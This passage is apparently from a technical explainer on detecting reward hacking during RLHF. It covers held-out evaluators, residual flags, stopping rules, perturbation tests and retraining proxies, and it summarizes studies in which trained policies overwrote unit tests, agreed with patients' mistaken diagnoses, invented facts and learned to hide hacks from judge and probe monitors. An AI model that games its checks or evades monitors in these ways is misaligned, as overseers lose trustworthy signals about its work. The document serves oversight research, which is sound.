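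To find out whether a flawed reward was responsible, the researchers also trained a question-answering policy that earned reward only for correct answers and a programming policy that earned reward only for code that passed every unit test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators who found the policy's explanations unconvincing often answered that they were unsure. The researchers concluded that the flawed reward had taught the original policies to exploit human weaknesses.

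Human approval was therefore an unreliable check, because people could endorse a proxy that rewarded persuasive errors and could miss real improvement when correct answers were poorly explained. The experiment is from 2024, and there seem to be few direct measurements of how far people share the errors of current AI judges. The expert grades used to check the rubric panel don't fill this gap, because experts who mark one criterion at a time are also limited to what the rubric covers.

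The evidence a rater can check probably matters as much as whether the rater is human. A rater who reads a medical answer without looking anything up judges it mostly by its plausibility, and the policy may have learned to produce plausible answers. Comparing the answer with a clinical guideline gives the rater evidence that the policy can't influence.

### Another vote or another source of information

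Adding more judges to a panel soon stops helping much. In Kohli's panel, five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent judges on average, and adding four more raised that number by only 0.22. The best reliable voting rule closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even though some of the rules used the correct labels to set their weights.

The mathematics experiments described earlier more directly compare adding votes with providing new information. Rentschler and Roberts found that giving one judge a few correct answers worked better than adding three judges. Zhou found that making the proxy write down its own answer first worked better than switching to another model family.

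These results suggest that giving an evaluator a different source of information helps more than adding another evaluator, but both results come from problems with a single checkable answer. For open-ended writing, the main evidence is that the result reversed when the panel judged without the rubric, and nobody has checked those verdicts against readers' preferences. A developer with a rubric-based proxy still has good reason to give the held-out judge a reliable source document, or at least different instructions, before paying for a second company's model to apply the same rubric.

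## From a gap to a decision about an output or a run

A developer who has chosen a held-out evaluator still needs a rule for acting on its scores. The developer can estimate the normal held-out score for outputs with a given proxy score, then flag outputs that score far below it. Flagging every output whose gap exceeds a fixed number works badly, because outputs with high proxy scores usually have wide gaps, even when they are good.

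### Putting both scores on the starting policy's scale

Before training, the developer samples outputs from the starting policy, scores them with both evaluators, and records each evaluator's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $S$ for the proxy's raw score and $H$ for the held-out evaluator's, the standardized scores are

$$s = \frac{S - \mu_S}{\sigma_S}, \qquad h = \frac{H - \mu_H}{\sigma_H}$$

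A score of 2 then means two standard deviations above the starting policy's average. The means and standard deviations have to stay fixed for the whole run. If the developer recalculated them at every checkpoint, both average scores would return to zero and the divergence would disappear.

Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores in this way, but they rescaled each proxy's scores so that the preference probabilities those scores implied best matched the gold reward model's on a validation set. That method suits reward models, whose score differences correspond to preference probabilities, but not a judge that marks outputs against criteria.

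Reward model scores need a further correction because they have no common zero across prompts. The developer can sample several starting responses to each prompt and subtract their mean score from every score on that prompt. With eight responses per prompt, the mean has a standard error of about a third of a standard deviation, so the correction adds some noise.

### Flagging an output that falls below its prediction

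If the two standardized scores have a correlation of $r$ on the starting policy's outputs, the line that best predicts the held-out score is $h = r s$. Actual held-out scores scatter around this line with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, the residual spread. The flag depends on an output's distance from the line, measured in residual spreads:

$$z = \frac{h - r s}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

In the following invented example, the correlation is 0.6, which makes the residual spread 0.8.

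| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy's score | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Held-out score | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Gap | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Predicted held-out score | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Held-out score minus prediction | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Distance in residual spreads | −0.5 | −1.75 |

B is more suspicious than A, although A's raw gap is slightly larger. A proxy score of 4.0 normally comes with a held-out score of about 2.4, so A's 2.0 is unremarkable. B's proxy score predicts an above-average held-out score, but its actual held-out score is well below average. If the residuals are normally distributed, about 31% of the starting policy's outputs fall at least as far below the line as A, and only 4% fall at least as far below it as B.

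The slope of 0.6 already allows for selection on noise. The proxy probably overrates A, but no more than it usually overrates outputs that score this high. The residual therefore helps in choosing which outputs to inspect, but it doesn't measure how much the proxy overrates them. It also doesn't reveal errors that the two evaluators share.

The rule would have caught the worst output in the earlier example with three possible outputs. A line fitted to the starting policy predicts a quality of 1.0 for that output, but its true quality is 0.4. If the held-out evaluator measured quality exactly, the output would lie 6.7 residual spreads below the line.

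The right threshold depends on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. If residuals are normally distributed, a threshold of −2 standard deviations flags 2.3% of outputs that aren't hacks. If 1% of outputs are hacks and the threshold catches 80% of them, 1,000 outputs produce 8 correct flags and about 23 false ones, so roughly one flag in four is correct. Judges that score on a coarse scale don't produce normally distributed residuals, so it is safer to set the threshold from the data, for instance at the value that 2% of the starting policy's residuals fall below. With 2,000 outputs from the starting policy, only 40 fall below that value.

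### Where the prediction is unsafe

Output A also shows the method's main weakness, which is extrapolation. If proxy scores are normally distributed, only about one output in 30,000 scores four or more standard deviations above the mean. A developer who fitted the line to 2,000 starting outputs almost certainly had none with a proxy score near A's, so there were no data in that range to support the prediction of 2.4.

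With 2,000 outputs, random error in the slope would typically move A's prediction by only 0.07. The larger risk is that the true relation is curved. If held-out scores normally stop rising beyond a proxy score of 2, the right prediction for A is 1.2, and A is better than expected. A ceiling on the held-out evaluator's scale has a similar effect. If that scale ends two standard deviations above the starting mean, every output with a proxy score above 3.3 falls below the line, however good it is.

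Best-of-n sampling can fill in the missing range. The highest proxy score among 1,000 outputs is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a few hundred such top-scoring outputs from the starting policy would show whether the line holds there. Choosing outputs by proxy score doesn't bias the line, because the line predicts the held-out score at a given proxy score. But some of the selected outputs may already exploit the proxy, and fitting the line to them would make the exploit look normal, so someone should read a sample before adding them to the baseline. Until the developer has data in that range, the developer should inspect any output that scores there, whatever its residual.

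### Reading the direction of both curves

Averaging the residual over a checkpoint's outputs turns the flag into a measure of the whole run. With 400 outputs, the standard error of this average is 0.04, so an average of −0.2 is five standard errors below zero. The simplified training step described earlier only reweights outputs by their proxy scores, so it doesn't change the average held-out score at each proxy score. A clearly negative average residual therefore suggests that the policy has begun to write kinds of outputs that the starting policy rarely produced, or that the line was wrong for high scores.

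The direction of each curve gives further clues. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) proposes names for the possible combinations of directions from one checkpoint to the next.

| Proxy's score | Held-out score | Abahana's name | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | The policy is improving, though the gap may still be widening |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | The policy is exploiting the proxy, or its new style causes new errors in the held-out evaluator |
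| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | Training has become unstable and the text is deteriorating |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | The proxy gives no credit for a real improvement, or the held-out evaluator overrates the change |

The second and third patterns are reasons to stop, but they need different fixes. A more accurate proxy won't help if the learning rate is too high. The names also don't cover a common case, in which the held-out score levels off while the proxy score keeps rising. Wang and colleagues' policies spent much of their training in that state.

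Abahana's data are better support for the vocabulary than for any claim about how often each pattern occurs. The policy was about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the study covered 64 prompts. Two AI judges, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, rated each reply once for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The classification used the direction in which the Claude judge's score changed, and almost any change counted.

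In the most aggressive training setting, there were 120 cases where the proxy's and the judge's scores for a prompt both changed. Of these, 26 were stable alignment, 37 reward hacking, 27 collapse and 30 under-alignment. If all four patterns were equally likely, counts at least this uneven would occur about half the time, so the data can't distinguish reward hacking from random variation in the scores. For checkpoint averages, 4 of 31 transitions counted as reward hacking, but none did once Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.1 points.

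Abahana also trained a model to predict which responses would turn into hacks at the next checkpoint. It gave future hacks a higher risk score than other cases 82% of the time, but only 17% of its warnings were right. Its most heavily weighted input was the judge's previous score. A hack is defined here partly by a fall in the judge's score, and a score that was high by luck tends to fall at the next checkpoint. The model may therefore have partly learned to detect lucky scores.

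When the scores of two held-out judges move in opposite directions, Abahana calls the result "evaluator gaming". This happened in 14 of 31 checkpoint transitions, which is close to the half expected if the scores moved randomly and independently. When changes below 0.1 were ignored, it happened in only one. The name is misleading because the policy receives no reward from held-out judges. A large and lasting split is still worth investigating. If the score from a judge that uses the proxy's rubric goes up while the score from a judge with a reliable source document goes down, a likely cause is an error shared by the proxy and the first judge.

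### Scoring every output or only some checkpoints

Deciding whether to flag each training output requires a held-out score for every one, which is expensive when the held-out evaluator is the better model. The table shows what each plan would cost in a hypothetical run of 600 steps with 2,000 responses per step, if the held-out judge, like the one Yang and colleagues used, is 20 times as expensive as the proxy.

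| What the held-out judge scores | Responses scored | Cost as a multiple of the proxy's |
|---|---|---|
| Every training output | 1,200,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 test responses every 20 steps | 30,000 | 0.5 |
| A random 1% of training outputs | 12,000 | 0.2 |

Periodic scoring is enough to draw both curves, and the developer can apply output-level flags to the same test responses. An exploit that works on 2% of prompts would affect about 20 of the 1,000 responses at each checkpoint, enough for a reviewer to notice a pattern among the flags. This check would miss an exploit that works only on the training prompts, which is a reason to score some training outputs too. The developer can mostly choose training outputs with high proxy scores, where successful exploits should be most common.

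### Stopping the run

The simplest response to a falling held-out score is to stop training and keep the best checkpoint. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that stops a run after two consecutive declines. They designed it for companies that train many customers' models on shared hardware, where stopping one run frees processors for the others. The rule uses only the held-out score. Ignoring the proxy score loses little when deciding whether to stop, because the width of the gap between the two scores doesn't show when quality peaks. The proxy's curve helps afterwards in working out what went wrong.

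The test used simulated training curves. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, it kept rising until the end, apart from noise. With an evaluation after every 15% of training, the rule stopped 99.3% of the hacking runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were hacking. A rule based on the flattening of the training loss caught only 38.3% of the hacking runs, because the loss flattened at about the same time in both kinds of run.

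The two-decline rule's reported false-positive rate of 1.5% slightly understates how often it stops healthy RLHF runs. Another rule, which stopped every RLHF run at a fixed point, had a reported rate of only 64.5%, even though it stopped all the healthy ones. The calculation must therefore include other kinds of training job, which the fixed-point rule never stopped. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the two-decline rule's rate is a little over 2%.

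Most of the hacking runs had little training left when the rule stopped them. For example, if the score peaks 60% of the way through training, the second decline comes at 90%. Overall, the rule saved only 9.9% of the planned computation. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24.1%, and evaluating after every 30% saved almost nothing. Stopping at the first decline was faster but ended 127 runs on average, though only about 90 were hacking.

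Noise in the held-out score made the rule less reliable. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 per evaluation, 91% of stops were correct and the rule caught 89% of hacking runs. At 0.12, these figures fell to 81% and 70%. Zhang and colleagues warn that noise that persists from one checkpoint to the next would probably cause more false alarms, and that the rule still needs to be tested on records of real training.

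The simulated healthy runs also never levelled off, although real ones often do. On a flat curve with independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of being in descending order. The rule has a 52% chance of stopping such a run within six evaluations and a 77% chance within ten. Stopping a run that is no longer improving does little harm, but a developer who treated each stop as a sign of reward hacking would often be wrong. More frequent evaluation makes this mistake more likely. A safer version of the rule would use the same prompts each time and require the score to fall at least two standard errors below its best value.

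### Sending flagged outputs to experts

An expert can resolve cases that the two scores leave unclear, but expert time is scarce. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) calculate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries at five minutes each would take one person more than four years. At the same speed, reviewing 100 flagged outputs would take about eight hours.

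It is less certain whether flags direct that time well. Gleave and Irving tested a related idea, using disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose which comparisons people should label. They used a 417-million-parameter language model and a pool of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, from which each method could choose 4,096. One method chose the comparisons on which the ensemble disagreed most. Another picked a member of the ensemble at random and followed its highest predictions. Neither produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing comparisons at random.

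To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels from a reward model trained on all the data, so they could calculate the ensemble's error on each comparison. Disagreement was positively but weakly correlated with error, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. With a correlation of 0.36 and normal distributions for both, the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement would have errors averaging about 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for the tenth with the largest errors.

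Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Their result is a reason to be wary of using disagreement within such an ensemble to choose outputs for review. It is weaker evidence about disagreement with an independent held-out evaluator, which they didn't test. They were also looking for the most useful outputs to label for training a reward model, which aren't necessarily the ones most likely to be hacks.

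A developer can test how well the flags identify hacks by giving experts a mixture of flagged and randomly chosen outputs, without revealing which is which. If the experts find hacks in 20 of 50 flagged outputs and 2 of 50 random ones, hacks are about ten times as common among the flagged outputs. The random outputs are also the only way to estimate how many hacks the flags miss, including those that fool both evaluators.

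### Penalizing or dropping flagged outputs

A developer can also act on flags automatically during training, by subtracting a penalty from the flagged output's reward or excluding the output from the update. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied such interventions with a 4-billion-parameter policy in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The policy could cheat by overwriting the tests for its code, agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses, or inventing facts in biographies. The monitors were AI judges and probes (small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations).

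In the coding task, most runs still ended in reward hacking when the researchers penalized outputs flagged by an ordinary judge or probe. The policy learned to make its hacks look innocent to the judge. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with one. When the probe was used instead, the policy first exploited the probe's existing mistakes and later changed its internal activations in ways that lowered the probe's score.

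A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that had access to the correct answers but gave wrong ones at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These simulated monitors did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because their errors had no pattern for the policy to learn.

The rewards help explain the difference. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. These figures are consistent with a penalty that cancels the 3 points for passing the tests and leaves 0.5 for code that runs. Under that penalty, a hack earns $3.5 - 3c$ on average if the monitor catches a fraction $c$ of hacks. Hacking earns more than honest attempts once $c$ drops below 75%, provided the false alarm rate stays the same. So even if a monitor catches 90%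 of hacks at first, hacking can become worthwhile again if the policy learns to hide enough of its hacks.

Wong and colleagues found that interventions passing more of the monitor's information to the policy suppress hacking more strongly, but more often teach the policy to evade the monitor. This favors moderate penalties over very frequent or severe ones. Dropping an output probably reveals less about the monitor than penalizing it, since the policy is neither rewarded for the output nor pushed away from it.

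### Retraining the proxy

Flags can also show that the proxy no longer works on the policy's current outputs. The developer can then collect new labels for those outputs, train a new proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$, the square root of the KL distance, in $k$ equal rounds with a fresh proxy for each. If distances add up and the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, each round contributes

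$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so retraining raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. It leaves the $\alpha$ term alone, which means that it doesn't reduce the part of the gap that comes from selection on noise.

With the earlier invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a single round peaks at a gold score of 1.8 when $d = 4.5$. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give 3.0, and in four, 4.3. These gains are probably too large. The formula is infinitely steep at the start of each round, so it overstates what very short rounds can achieve. Its predicted benefit also grows without limit as the number of rounds $k$ increases. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds.

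The closest experiment gives qualified support for retraining but none for the formula. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF using a policy with 410 million parameters and proxy reward models with 70 and 160 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions. Gold scores rose and overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most methods the improvements became smaller after the third round. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method.

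A logarithm also predicts shrinking benefits, since $\log k$ increases by 0.69 with the second round but only 0.29 with the fourth. But many other curves would show the same slowdown. Each round in the experiment also appears to have been a full training run of 6,000 steps, whereas the formula divides one fixed distance into shorter rounds.

Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest labels or a sample of constant size. Some of that advantage may come from having more data. By the fourth round, the combined set had four times as many comparisons as in the first round, and Gao and colleagues' proxies had barely beaten chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

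Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but discarded earlier progress. The alternatives, which built on policies from earlier rounds, often failed to recover from early overoptimization. A developer who retrains the proxy after detecting a hack should therefore consider restarting from a checkpoint saved before the hack appeared.

### Testing the proxy with rewritten outputs

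Perturbation tests check for reward hacking without a second judge. The self-internalization gap doesn't need one either, but it uses the policy's own probabilities, while a perturbation test measures how the proxy's score changes when the text changes. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) change an output's format while keeping its meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. They also reword the content while keeping the format. The proxy scores five versions of each kind.

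If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ is the average drop in score after the format changes and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ the average drop after the content changes, the test statistic is

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}}}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The test flags an output when $G$ exceeds 0.6, meaning that most of the measured sensitivity is to format. In one of the paper's examples, a sound summary lost 0.08 when its format changed and 0.15 when its content did, so $G$ was 0.35. A padded summary lost 0.31 from the change of format and gained 0.12 from the change of content. That gives $G = 1.6$, although the paper describes the statistic as lying between 0 and 1. The verdict is still sensible in this case, but if the gain from rewording were larger than the loss from reformatting, $G$ would be negative and the test would miss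 the problem.

The content changes also had to preserve most of the meaning, so they measure the proxy's sensitivity to wording more than to substance. Removing a key fact would better show whether the proxy rewards facts.

The researchers evaluated a detector that combines this test with two others on 1,200 human-labelled outputs. Between 72% and 74% of its flags were correct, and it caught 75% to 79% of the hacks. These are ranges because the paper's summaries give different figures. The next table separates the perturbation test from a second component, which tracks how well the proxy's scores correlate with human ratings. The researchers constructed the last three kinds of hack in the table to defeat the perturbation test.

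| Kind of hack | Caught by perturbation | Caught by tracking the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits format | 76% | 48% |
| States falsehoods confidently | 14% | 70% |
| Agrees with the user's mistakes | 12% | 67% |
| Invents citations | 18% | 71% |

Reformatting a false statement as a bullet point doesn't make it true, and a proxy that scored it as true before the change will usually do so afterwards. The correlation tracker does much better on such cases, but it needs human ratings and is itself another comparison with a held-out evaluator. With GPT-4 as the proxy, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the tracker gave its warning at the fourth. Across all the conditions, warnings came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

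Perturbation tests are most useful where the gap between the proxy and the held-out judge is weakest as evidence, such as when both overrate the same feature. If both overrate headings, removing the headings lowers both scores, so a developer can run the test on both judges to look for a shared preference. But someone has to think of the feature first, whereas a held-out judge can give a low score to an exploit that nobody anticipated, unless it overrates the exploit too.

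### How acting on held-out scores uses them up

A held-out score is informative because training hasn't selected for outputs that exploit the evaluator's errors. Every action based on the score introduces some of that selection, and some actions introduce far more than others.

Choosing a checkpoint is among the mildest uses of a held-out evaluator. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each average has a standard error of 0.04, the highest held-out score will overstate that checkpoint's quality by about 0.07. Scoring that checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias, but not the evaluator's consistent errors. If the evaluator overrates long answers, the checkpoint with the longest ones will tend to score highest, and a developer who compares dozens of runs with the same evaluator will gradually select settings that produce long answers.

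Penalizing the gap goes much further, because it puts the held-out evaluator into the reward. If the developer subtracts $\lambda$ times the gap, the new reward is

$$S - \lambda\,(S - H) = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda H$$

This is a weighted average of the two scores, so training with the penalty means training on an ensemble of the two. As with the two averaged evaluators described earlier, a small gap after this training is not evidence that the proxy's errors are gone.

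Penalties for flagged outputs have a similar but less direct effect. The policy can avoid a flag by improving its answer or by exploiting the held-out evaluator's errors just enough to pass. The closest experimental evidence is the evasion that Wong and colleagues observed, although their monitors looked for hacking rather than scoring quality. If the evaluator supplies the labels for retraining, it also stops being an independent check, because the next proxy will learn its mistakes along with its judgements.

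A developer with several evaluators can use each for a different purpose. An evaluator that penalizes outputs or labels new training data should count as part of the proxy from then on. The developer can use a second to decide when to stop training and reserve a third, ideally a group of experts with reliable sources who review a random sample, for checking the final policy. If a bad result from the experts leads the developer to change the reward and train again, their judgements also influence training, but a single decision carries far less information about their errors into training than a penalty at every step would.
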